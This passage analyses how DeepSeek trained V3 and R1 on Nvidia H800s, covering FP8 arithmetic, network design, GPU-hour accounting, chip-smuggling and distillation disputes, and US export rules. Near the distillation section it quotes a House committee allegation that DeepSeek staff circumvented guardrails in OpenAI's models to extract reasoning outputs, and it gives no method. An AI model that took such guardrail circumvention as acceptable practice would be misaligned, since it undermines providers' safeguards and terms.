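Even with overlap, DeepSeek had little room to spare, so it also made the messages smaller and paid close attention to the network between nodes. The 2022 rule did not limit number formats or network equipment.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Computers store fractional numbers much like scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent for the scale and a mantissa for the digits. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. The version of FP8 that DeepSeek used has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits. An FP8 number takes half the space of a BF16 number, and the H100 and H800 can multiply FP8 matrices up to twice as fast. But FP8 has only 8 values between one power of two and the next, compared with 128 for BF16.

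DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the heavy arithmetic, including all three multiplications that each weight matrix needs during training: one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of its input and one for the gradient of its weights. It kept BF16 or the 32-bit format FP32 for steps that are sensitive to rounding or take too little compute to matter, namely the tables that turn tokens into numbers and back, the router, normalisation and the attention calculation. It stored the gradients and the master copy of the weights in FP32. Zhao and colleagues say that no open-source large model had used FP8 for training before V3, although Nvidia's software had supported it for some time.

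### Scaling in groups of 128

This version of FP8 can hold numbers up to 448 and loses precision below 1/64. Software therefore multiplies the numbers by a scaling factor that moves the largest one to the top of the range. If a whole matrix shares one factor, a single outlier pushes everything else towards the bottom. Numbers smaller than about 1/29,000 of the outlier lose precision, and those smaller than about 1/460,000 of it become zero.

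DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scaling factor. For activations, a group is 128 neighbouring numbers of one token (1x128), so the 7,168 numbers that represent a token in V3 form 56 groups. For weights, a group is a 128 by 128 square. An outlier therefore reduces precision only within its own group. DeepSeek also calculates each factor from the current numbers, whereas other FP8 software estimates it from earlier batches. The small groups let DeepSeek use the FP8 format with more mantissa bits throughout, while other software switches to a format with a wider range for the backward pass.

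The backward pass uses some matrices with their rows and columns swapped, so DeepSeek has to regroup 1x128 strips into 128x1 strips. Square groups would have avoided this work, so the company tried them for the activation gradients. A model with 16 billion parameters then diverged, meaning that its training broke down, in a run of about 300 billion tokens. DeepSeek suspects that gradients differ greatly from token to token, so that one token with large values degrades those of the other 127 tokens in its square.

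### Keeping the sums accurate

Each number in a matrix product is a sum of many products, 7,168 for the first matrix of a V3 expert. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H800, the tensor cores keep only about 14 bits of the running sum in FP8 mode. As the sum grows, rounding erases small additions, just as adding 0.4 to 10,000 changes nothing on a calculator with five digits. When DeepSeek multiplied two random matrices with sums of 4,096 products, the largest error was nearly 2%.

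To fix this, DeepSeek interrupted the sum after every 128 products. The GPU copies the partial sum to its general-purpose cores, which add the partial sums in FP32, and the tensor cores start again from zero. This is also a convenient time to apply the scaling factors, since each group of 128 has its own. Two sets of threads take turns, so one multiplies while the other copies. According to DeepSeek, 128 was the shortest interval that clearly improved accuracy without a substantial slowdown.

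The copying still reduces efficiency somewhat, and DeepSeek called the method a compromise forced by the hardware. It asked chipmakers to build both accurate sums and group scaling into the tensor cores. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, directly supports scaling in small groups.

### How much accuracy FP8 cost

DeepSeek tested the method by training two models, each in both FP8 and BF16. One had about 16 billion parameters and was trained on 1.33 trillion tokens, and the other had about 230 billion parameters and was trained on 0.9 trillion. For both models, the loss, which is the prediction error that training reduces, differed by less than 0.25% between the two formats. DeepSeek considers this well within the normal variation between training runs.

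That difference is small but not obviously negligible, since a gap of only 0.22% decided DeepSeek's comparison of two ways of balancing experts. The tests therefore indicate at most a small loss of accuracy. The largest model tested was about a third of V3's size, and nobody has published a BF16 version of V3 to compare with.

Later chips extend the same idea to 4-bit formats. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that training on Blackwell gave relative loss errors of about 1.5% with NVFP4 and 2.5% with MXFP4 compared with BF16, even though about 15% of the model stayed in BF16. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) claims to have closed this gap for a mixture-of-experts model using MXFP4.

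### Faster arithmetic and smaller messages

FP8 gave DeepSeek two separate benefits, and only one of them concerns the links.

FP8 speeds up arithmetic on an H100 just as much, so this gain is unrelated to the bandwidth cut. It is also unclear how much V3 gained. DeepSeek says FP8 doubles the speed in theory, but Zhao and colleagues measured an average of 385 trillion useful operations per second per GPU, which is 39% of the H800's BF16 peak and about a fifth of its FP8 peak. However, that average includes the time GPUs spent waiting.

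Smaller messages do relate to the links. Before a token travels to its experts, DeepSeek converts its activations to FP8. This costs no additional accuracy, because the experts' first multiplication takes FP8 inputs anyway and the conversion simply happens before the trip. The results return in BF16, because DeepSeek wanted to preserve precision there. The backward pass follows the same pattern. For one token in one layer, with an average of 3.5 copies leaving the node, the InfiniBand traffic is:

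| One token, one layer | All messages in BF16 | V3's method |
|---|---|---|
| One copy on the way to the experts | 14,336 bytes | 7,168 bytes |
| 3.5 copies on the way to the experts | 50 KB | 25 KB |
| 3.5 sums on the way back | 50 KB | 50 KB |
| Forward and backward pass together | 201 KB | 151 KB |
| Time at 50 GB/s | 4.0 µs | 3.0 µs |
| Time at 40 GB/s | 5.0 µs | 3.8 µs |

The outward traffic halves, apart from the 56 scaling factors that add a little to each FP8 copy. Total traffic falls by only a quarter, which is equivalent to making the links a third faster. That is much less than the 2.25-fold difference in NVLink speed between the H100 and the H800, and H100 owners can compress their messages too.

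Faster arithmetic also makes the links more of a problem. If a GPU reaches half its peak speed, V3's computing takes about 8.3 µs per token and layer in BF16 and 4.1 µs in FP8. BF16 messages take 4 to 5 µs to send, so they easily finish during BF16 computing but barely finish, or don't finish, during FP8 computing. At 40 GB/s, a GPU that computed in FP8 but sent BF16 messages would wait about 0.9 µs per token and layer, which would make training about 22% slower. On these assumptions, DeepSeek needed smaller messages to get the full benefit of faster arithmetic.

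If the real run computed more slowly than assumed, it had more time for communication than this suggests. At the speed Zhao and colleagues report, each GPU took about 10.6 µs per token and layer, including all delays. If most of that was computing, BF16 messages would have fitted within the computing time too. DeepSeek's 1:1 ratio of computing to communication time suggests they would not have, but the company has not published a run with FP8 computing and BF16 messages, which would settle the question.

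FP8 also saved memory, because the GPUs could store most activations for the backward pass in 8 bits. The savings made it easier to avoid tensor parallelism on the slower NVLink.

### A logarithmic format that DeepSeek dropped

The results sent back in BF16 make up two-thirds of the remaining traffic. Zhao and colleagues say they were testing FP8 and other formats for these results, and they describe one they invented, LogFMT.

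LogFMT takes a group of 128 numbers and finds the logarithms of the smallest and largest absolute values. It divides the range between them into equal steps, so the ratio between neighbouring values is constant. It stores each number as a sign and a step count, with one code reserved for zero. An 8-bit version has 126 steps. If the largest number in a group is 1,000 times the smallest, neighbouring values differ by 5.6%, compared with 7% to 12.5% in the FP8 version that DeepSeek used. The steps become larger as the range widens, so the advantage disappears in groups with a very wide range.

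The engineers tested LogFMT on dense models with about 7 billion parameters, rounding each block's output to imitate the results that experts send back. Training was more accurate with the 8-bit version than with either version of FP8, and with a 10-bit version it came close to BF16's accuracy. Sending V3's results in 10 bits would have cut the exchange by another quarter, from 151 to 113 KB.

DeepSeek dropped LogFMT because converting to and from it takes too long. The tensor cores can't multiply numbers in that format, so the GPU would have to convert every message back to BF16 or FP8 on arrival. Hopper chips are slow at logarithms and exponentials, and combining the conversion with the exchange added 50% to 100% overhead. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future chips or network cards should do this compression in dedicated circuits.

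### One network card per GPU

The eight 400 Gbps Nvidia ConnectX-7 InfiniBand cards in each of DeepSeek's nodes could not make up for the H800's slower NVLink, although Zhao and colleagues present them that way. H100 servers typically have one card per GPU too. The H800 has 250 GB/s less NVLink bandwidth in each direction than the H100, and a card carries 50 GB/s, so making up the difference would take five additional cards per GPU, or 40 per node. The GPU couldn't run that many at full speed, because its PCIe connection carries only 64 GB/s in each direction and a single card uses most of that.

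The cards were still essential to the exchange between experts. They didn't count toward the 2022 rule's limit, because the Bureau of Industry and Security included only each chip's own inputs and outputs.

The control also did not cover the network cards and switches themselves, because they do far too little arithmetic to reach its processing threshold. A ConnectX-7 card is below the bandwidth threshold of 600 GB/s as well. A 64-port switch was not covered even though it can move 6,400 GB/s in both directions combined, more than ten times that threshold.

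The rule's supercomputer provision had a wider reach and could in principle cover network equipment for a large enough cluster.

### Eight networks side by side

DeepSeek connected its nodes through a "fat tree", a layered network of switches with as much capacity going up from each switch as down. With 64-port switches, each switch in the lower layer connects 32 GPUs and uses its other 32 ports to reach the upper layer. A two-layer tree can therefore connect 2,048 GPUs with 64 lower and 32 upper switches. Larger clusters normally need a third layer, which adds equipment and delay.

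DeepSeek instead built eight separate two-layer networks, which it calls planes. The first GPU of every node is on the first plane, the second GPU on the second plane, and so on. Eight planes of 2,048 GPUs make 16,384. Zhao and colleagues compare the designs using a published method for estimating costs, so these are not the prices DeepSeek paid:

| Network of 64-port switches | Largest number of GPUs | Switches | Estimated cost | Cost per GPU |
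|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, one plane | 2,048 | 96 | $9 million | $4,390 |
| Two layers, eight planes | 16,384 | 768 | $72 million | $4,390 |
| Three layers | 65,536 | 5,120 | $491 million | $7,500 |

If a three-layer network cost the same per GPU at a smaller size, connecting 16,384 GPUs with one would cost about $123 million, or $51 million more than with eight planes.

The disadvantage is that GPUs in different positions can't reach each other directly across nodes. A message from the first GPU of one node to the third GPU of another has to switch planes inside a node, over NVLink or PCIe. DeepSeek's routing already works this way in training. The design therefore depends on NVLink, which Nvidia slowed on the H800, but it was still fast enough to forward the tokens. Switching planes adds some delay during inference.

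To check the design, the engineers rewired their cluster and trained V3 on 2,048 GPUs with both layouts. Training processed 272.80 billion tokens per day with eight planes and 272.52 billion with a conventional single plane, a difference within normal fluctuation. Each GPU exchanged expert traffic at more than 40 GB/s on the eight-plane network.

A cluster of 2,048 GPUs needs 96 switches whether they form a single plane or eight planes of 12, so the eight planes did not save DeepSeek any switches. Their remaining advantage was that congestion on one plane couldn't spread to the others. They would have cut costs only in a larger cluster.

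### Why the cluster stopped at about two thousand GPUs

According to Zhao and colleagues, the network could in theory serve 16,384 GPUs, but "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek deployed just over two thousand, so V3 ran on an eighth of the GPUs that the design allowed. This is one of the few places where DeepSeek's engineers attribute a limit on their work to regulation, and the limit is on the number of chips.

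They don't say which policy they mean. The most obvious candidate is the October 2023 rule, which ended sales of the H800. They could also mean the supercomputer provision, which might have covered a cluster of about 3,000 H800s, or Chinese policy. The figure describes only this cluster. The design could hold at most 16,384 GPUs, but that doesn't show that DeepSeek had the money or the plans to buy that many.

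## What the V3 run establishes and what is disputed

DeepSeek's main evidence that these methods worked together is the small amount of GPU time it reported for V3. DeepSeek counts in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
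| Post-training, which turns the model into a chat assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, so the total is roughly what another company would have paid to rent the GPUs. DeepSeek wrote that the total covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments (trial runs that change one feature at a time) on architectures, algorithms and data.

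Much of the press coverage in January 2025 treated the $5.6 million figure as the full cost of developing the model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, a newsletter from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, objected that this mistakes one item on a product's parts list for the cost of the whole product. They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. At the average price per GPU that this implies, V3's 2,048 GPUs would have cost about $55 to $65 million to buy, while $5.6 million is about two months' rent on them.

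Allen wrongly told a House subcommittee in his 2025 testimony, *DeepSeek*, that the figure leaves out post-training. DeepSeek's total includes post-training, which took only 0.2% of the GPU hours.

### Checking the figures

Dividing 2.664 million GPU-hours by 2,048 GPUs gives 1,301 hours, or 54 days. The GPU-hour total is exactly 14.8 trillion training tokens times DeepSeek's rounded rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion, so the company probably calculated it from that rate rather than adding up logged machine time. The total may therefore leave out stops for repairs, though these were probably short, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

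Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek measured 272.8 billion tokens per day in their network test, and at that rate the whole run would also take 54 days. They also report 19.9 seconds per training step. Each step processes a batch of 15,360 texts with 4,096 tokens each, or 62.9 million tokens, which again gives about 273 billion tokens per day.

The amount of arithmetic is plausible too. At 250 billion operations per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.7 trillion trillion operations. To finish in the reported GPU-hours, each H800 would have to average 386 trillion operations per second, or 39% of its peak on 16-bit numbers.

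All these inputs come from DeepSeek, so the agreement shows only that its account is consistent. An outside estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, also supports that account. *What went into training DeepSeek R1* starts from V3's architecture and counts six operations per active parameter and token, which gives slightly fewer operations than DeepSeek's own count. Epoch AI found the reported hours "if anything high" for such a model and saw no evidence that DeepSeek had understated them.

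Published figures for how fully V3 used its GPUs range from 23% to 44%, although they all describe the same run:

| Who counted | Operations per second per GPU | Peak used for comparison | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, only the attention work the model needs | 385 trillion | 989 trillion (16-bit) | 39% |
| Zhao and colleagues, the full attention matrix | 432 trillion | 989 trillion (16-bit) | 44% |
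| Epoch AI | about 343 trillion | 1,500 trillion (8-bit, plug-in card) | 23% |
| Epoch AI's count with the peak of DeepSeek's modules | about 343 trillion | 1,979 trillion (8-bit) | 17% |

The 8-bit peak is the stricter yardstick, because V3 did most of its matrix multiplication in FP8.

Because utilisation was so low, Epoch AI thought the real puzzle was why V3 had cost so much, and it attributed the cost to traffic between experts. It estimated that sending every token to eight experts over InfiniBand, in 16-bit numbers and without optimisations, would take more than 11 days in the forward pass alone. Including the return trips and the backward pass, communication could have taken longer than the 55-day run.

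Timings from Zhao and colleagues show where part of the remaining loss arose. Of the 19.9 seconds in a step, overlapped pairs of forward and backward passes took 14.0, passes that apparently had no partner took 3.6, and the weight update took 0.3. The GPUs sat idle in the pipeline bubble for the other 2.1 seconds, about a tenth of the step. DeepSeek has not published how much of the 14.0 seconds was lost to waiting for NVLink rather than to slow arithmetic, the SMs reserved for messages or other causes.

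### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published 30.84 million GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained on H100s. That is 11 times V3's total, and commentators often cite the gap as a measure of DeepSeek's efficiency. Most of it comes from the design of the two models:

| | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | H800 | H100 | |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million | 30.84 million | 11.1 |
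| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 |
| Operations per token | 250 billion | 2,448 billion | 9.8 |
| Total operations (trillion trillion) | 3.7 | 38.2 | 10.3 |
| Average speed per GPU (operations per second) | 369 trillion | 344 trillion | |

Meta's GPU-hours were 11.1 times V3's. A factor of 10.3 comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which cut the arithmetic to about a tenth. The remaining 7% is a difference in average speed per GPU. Meta's hours may include work beyond the main run, in which case the true speed difference is smaller or even reversed.

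Nearly equal speeds are also less impressive for DeepSeek than they look. DeepSeek used FP8 while Meta trained in 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek lost much of that advantage to the overheads of a mixture-of-experts model, such as the SMs that move tokens.

None of the tenfold saving comes from the H800, and Meta could have trained a model like V3 on its H100s. The chip may have influenced V3 indirectly, since a company with few GPUs has a strong reason to choose a design that needs little arithmetic. But that reason would apply equally to a small cluster of H100s.

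The saving also depends on the dense model used for comparison, and Llama 3.1 405B needs a lot of computing. According to Zhao and colleagues, a dense model with 72 billion parameters needs 394 billion operations per token, only 1.6 times as many as V3. Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3 70B took about twice as much total computing as V3 and scored clearly worse on benchmarks. It attributes V3's advantage to better methods, including its compressed form of attention, and perhaps to better data.

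### V3's standing at the end of 2024

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and called it the strongest open base model available. In DeepSeek's own tests, the chat version scored 88.5 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These scores were close to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 did better than both on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese and worse on the English equivalent. On software engineering tasks, it scored slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

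When V3 was released in December 2024, GPT-4o was seven months old. Patel and colleagues estimated that training methods improve by a factor of four per year. At that rate, a model from December 2024 should need a little less than half the computing of an equally good one from May. Allen considered DeepSeek's models of January 2025 comparable to the best American models of the previous summer, and Epoch AI judged V3 to be about six months behind the leading American companies. Many models have since overtaken V3, so these judgements describe its position at release.

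### R1 and its hardware

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems at length before it answers. DeepSeek made it by training V3's base model further, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers to a question and training makes the kinds that earn a higher reward more likely.

DeepSeek at first gave no cost for R1. Patel and colleagues suspected that the company had left it out on purpose, because the true figure would reveal more GPUs than it had admitted to. DeepSeek supplied the numbers in September 2025, in the supplement to a peer-reviewed version of its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025):

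| Part of the work | Hardware | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, a first version | 512 H800s for 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s for about 80 hours | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Creating training data | | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 figure covers only R1's additional training, though some headlines gave it as the cost of the whole model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds roughly $6 million for the base model. Like V3's figure, the $294,000 excludes failed attempts and experiments. Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million for R1, with an uncertainty it described as large.

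The R1 run seems to have used its GPUs much less fully than the V3 run did. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, about 5.3 million in total. If an answer averaged 4,000 tokens, as Epoch AI estimated, and each token took about 300 billion operations, the GPUs ran at about 2% of their 16-bit peak, or 4% if the answers were twice as long. Such low use is normal when a run spends most of its time generating text, which depends mainly on memory speed. R1 is therefore weak evidence about the H800's interconnect.

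### Whether DeepSeek had more or other chips

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, guessed that Wang was repeating a November 2024 post in which Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said DeepSeek had "over 50k Hopper GPUs". Hopper GPUs include not only H100s but also H800s and the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule.

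At the end of January, Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek and High-Flyer shared about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, spread over several locations and used for trading, research, training and serving users. In *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the press release for its April 2025 report, the House Select Committee on China said that DeepSeek had reportedly used over 60,000 Nvidia chips, which "may have been obtained in circumvention" of export controls.

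The committee's figure is not a second piece of evidence. According to Claims Journal (2025), the committee took it from SemiAnalysis. Allen lists the components of the SemiAnalysis estimate, and they explain the step from 50,000 to 60,000, which is the addition of older A100s:

| Chip | Estimated number | Could a Chinese company buy it lawfully? |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Yes, until August 2022 |
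| H800 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000 | Yes, when SemiAnalysis published its estimate |
| H100 | 10,000 | No |

High-Flyer bought its 10,000 A100s in 2021, before any restriction. By SemiAnalysis's estimate, five-sixths of the chips could have been lawful purchases, and the smuggling allegation concerns the H100s. SemiAnalysis cites anonymous industry sources for its numbers, so outsiders can't check them.

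In June 2025, American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s obtained after the controls began. Nvidia answered that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Neither side published evidence. Allen points out that DeepSeek would have good reason to hide any H100s, since disclosing them would mean admitting to a breach of American law. He found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, but industry sources told him that it was under way by early 2024, well before DeepSeek released V3.

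DeepSeek's papers have not named all the hardware the company used. It first acknowledged owning A100s in the September 2025 supplement, where it said it had used them with a smaller model to prepare for R1. This broke no rules, and the A100 cluster was already public knowledge.

Thompson argues that a company with plenty of H100s would have had little reason to develop many of V3's techniques, which make the most of limited bandwidth between chips. Allen cites this as strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s for the V3 run, but most of those techniques would also have made sense on H100s. The NVLink speed that DeepSeek's engineers report, 160 GB/s out of a possible 200, is more specific evidence because it matches the H800. It shows that they worked on H800s, though not that every GPU in the run was one.

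The reported GPU-hours can't show whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s, because both chips do arithmetic at the same speed. But the reported run would have taken less than two months on about a fifth of the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributes to DeepSeek, so it does not require a hidden cluster.

A larger stock of chips matters more for the cost of the work before the final run. Running 10,000 H800s for a year would yield 87.6 million GPU-hours, 31 times what DeepSeek reported for V3. Some of that time would have gone to trading and to serving users, but the remainder could still have far exceeded the final run. CyberScoop, in its coverage of the House report, wrote that High-Flyer initially invested at least $420 million in DeepSeek.

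### How far Nvidia's engineers helped

After its April report, the House Select Committee on China asked Nvidia for records. On 28 January 2026 its chairman, John Moolenaar, described some of them in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that Nvidia staff had helped DeepSeek achieve "major training efficiency gains" and had allowed it to get near-frontier performance from H800s, which in his view undermined the limits that the export rule was meant to impose (House Select Committee on China, 2026).

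Moolenaar supported the claim with two quotations from Nvidia's records. One credits the gains to an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware", and the other gives V3's training compute as 2.788 million GPU-hours. Both phrases also appear word for word in DeepSeek's published report on V3. Nvidia employees were most likely summarising that report, so the quotations are poor evidence of what Nvidia's engineers did. Moolenaar did not name any technique the engineers contributed or any problem they solved, though he may have seen other records that he did not quote.

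Nvidia probably still gave DeepSeek some help. It routinely supports its large customers, and DeepSeek was writing unusually low-level code for Nvidia's chips. Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as a legitimate partner "deserving of standard technical support", and that nothing public at the time connected DeepSeek with the Chinese military. He also quoted Nvidia's explanation that the relationship was meant to promote the AI "ecosystem" and improve Nvidia's own products.

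In its public reply, Nvidia said that China had more than enough domestic chips for its military and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology, according to a Reuters story printed in The Standard. The reply did not address the engineering question. Reuters also reported that the documents cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, the year DeepSeek released both V2 and V3.

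If Nvidia's role was large, the run is weaker evidence of what a Chinese company could do with H800s on its own. It would still show what the chip can do, and the rule did not stop Nvidia from selling it.

### Whether V3 and R1 learned from other models' outputs

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this openly with its own models, using an early version of R1 to improve V3's reasoning in post-training. The dispute is over whether it also distilled OpenAI's models. The House committee said that DeepSeek had trained on material it had unlawfully obtained from American models. In its report, which cites OpenAI, the committee wrote that DeepSeek employees "circumvented guardrails in OpenAI's models to extract reasoning outputs", as quoted by Calcalist. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's data came from OpenAI, whose terms of service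 forbid this use.

OpenAI competes with DeepSeek and was describing what it had seen on its own systems, which outsiders can't inspect. DeepSeek denies the central charge. According to Particle.news' *Nature Publishes DeepSeek R1 Paper, Detailing $294,000 Training and H800 Cluster*, DeepSeek said that R1 did not learn by copying other models' reasoning, but acknowledged that its base model had probably been trained on some AI-generated text from the web.

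R1-Zero offers some support for the denial. DeepSeek trained it directly from the base model, with no examples of reasoning to imitate, and rewarded only correct answers in the required format. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. If DeepSeek reported the experiment accurately, it had a way to produce reasoning without another company's model. The result can't show what was in the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train the base model. Unlike R1-Zero, the final R1 also started from several thousand written examples.

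If V3 was trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, that would change how to interpret its benchmark scores more than its GPU-hours. Training on text from a stronger model can make a model better for the same amount of computing, so part of V3's quality might be due to OpenAI's spending. The 2,048 H800s would have processed tokens at the same speed whatever the source of the text.

### What the founder said about chips

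Liang Wenfeng, who founded High-Flyer and DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024, five months before V3 came out, that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. He did not single out the speed of the links between chips.

Liang also co-wrote the paper by Zhao and colleagues, in which DeepSeek's engineers blame policy and regulation for limiting their cluster to just over 2,000 GPUs. That is hard to reconcile with the company having 10,000 H800s, unless they were in different places or in use for other work, as Patel and colleagues believe. Liang had an interest in stressing the shortage because it makes DeepSeek's results more impressive. Still, a company with tens of thousands of GPUs can be short of them when its American competitors have many more.

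### The comparison that is missing

Nobody seems to have published results from training V3 or a similar model on 2,048 H100s with the same network cards. Without that run, no one can say how much time DeepSeek lost to the H800's slower NVLink. The loss may have been close to zero, since InfiniBand was the bottleneck. Even if H100s had cut the pre-training hours by a fifth, which seems high, DeepSeek would have saved about 530,000 GPU-hours, or $1.1 million at the rental price it assumed.

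The test would be short, because a training step takes 20 seconds and a few hundred steps would give a reliable average. It would need HAI-LLM, which was not part of DeepSeek's February 2025 release. It would also measure only V3 as DeepSeek designed it for the H800. A team that designed a model for H100s from the start might split its layers differently or send each token to more experts, and a rerun of V3 would not measure the gain from those changes.

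## From a limit on links to limits on computing power

The October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) ended sales of the H800 by replacing the 2022 conditions on computing speed and link bandwidth with two measures of computing power alone. It took effect on 17 November 2023.

### Why BIS dropped the bandwidth condition

BIS wrote that, after studying the first year of the controls, it had learned that certain chips outside them offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the chips they covered. It did not name the uncovered chips in that passage, but the A800 and H800 fit the description. BIS wrote that it was changing the thresholds to cover chips that fell below the 2022 limits but were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications.

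BIS attributed this conclusion to open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community but published no measurements, so it is unclear how small a slowdown it considered "nearly comparable". The estimate of a 12% longer training time for Llama 3.1 405B on H800s would fit the phrase. DeepSeek's V3 came out 14 months later, so it played no part in the decision.

Some commenters also asked for a simpler or clearer test. One wanted an exact definition of the "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate", and another pointed out that the industry has no consistent definition of an "operation". BIS agreed that the speed calculation was ambiguous and simplified the test.

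BIS's reply to the question about the transfer rate contradicts the rule. BIS wrote that it was keeping this measure in classification 3A090, but the new thresholds for that class do not use it. The reply may be left over from an earlier draft. In another reply, BIS confirmed that it had never meant the controls to cover telecommunications equipment such as routers and switches, so the chip test still did not cover the network between servers.

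### Total processing performance and performance density

Total processing performance (TPP) is the 2022 measure of computing speed with a stricter way of counting. BIS counts multiply-accumulates, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and treats each as two operations:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

An H100 does about 495 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800, the same as under the old method.

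The second measure is new:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

The area includes only logic made with the three-dimensional transistors of advanced manufacturing processes. BIS added the density measure to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. If a manufacturer divided the H800's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below the main threshold of 4,800. But each would have a quarter of the H800's speed and a quarter of its area, so the density would be unchanged and the chips would still need a licence. To bring the density below the limit of 5.92, the manufacturer would have to make each chip 3.3 times as large and pay for 3.3 times as much silicon.

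For data-centre chips, the rule created two classes:

| Class | TPP | Performance density | For sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, which BIS will normally refuse |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, which BIS will normally refuse |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |
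| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notice to BIS, which has 25 days to object |

Chips that Nvidia doesn't design or market for data centres, such as most of its video game chips, are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800.

Data-centre chips with a TPP below 1,600 fall outside both classes, whatever their density. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,582 each would together match the TPP of one H800, but the buyer would have to connect ten times as many chips, which would bring back the communication problem that BIS relied on in 2022.

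### The H800 under the new test

The H800's TPP of about 15,800 is 3.3 times the threshold. Its performance density is 15,800 divided by its area of 814 square millimetres, or about 19.4, also 3.3 times the limit. No change to its links could have brought it back within the limits.

The A800 exceeded the new limits only narrowly. Its TPP of 4,992 is 4% above the threshold. Dividing that by its chip area of 826 square millimetres gives a performance density of 6.04, 2% above the limit. BIS had evidently set the new limits, like the old ones, to cover the A100, which has the same figures.

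### How the H20 reversed the design

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, belonged to the same generation as the H100 and H800. A chip with the area of an H100 stays outside both classes only if its TPP is below 2,400, which at that size also keeps its density below 3.2. The H20 does 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% under the limit. Its density is 2.9.

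Nvidia therefore cut the H20's computing speed to 15% of the H100's. It kept NVLink at the full 900 GB/s and gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100, because the 2023 rule didn't limit link speed or memory. The H20 would also have passed the 2022 test despite its fast links. But Chinese buyers in 2022 would have had little reason to train on it, because the A800 was available and more than twice as fast.

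| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillion) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| NVLink, both directions (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

The effect on real work depends on which of these specifications is the bottleneck. The next table applies the earlier estimates for Llama 3.1 405B on eight GPUs to the H20. It assumes that every chip reaches about half its peak speed and that NVLink traffic does not overlap with computation.

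| Work on eight GPUs | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on 1,000 tokens | 676 ms | 757 ms | about 4,150 ms |
| Reading 1,000 tokens of a prompt | 236 ms | 276 ms | about 1,400 ms |
| Writing one token for a single user | 15.2 ms | 15.3 ms | 12.8 ms |
| Writing one token for each of 32 users | 18.6 ms | 19.9 ms | about 45 ms |

The H800 is suited to nearly all the work that an H100 does. The H20 is poorly suited to training and to processing long prompts, since it takes about six times as long as an H100 at both. It is better than the H100 or the H800 at generating answers for a few users at a time, because its memory is faster.

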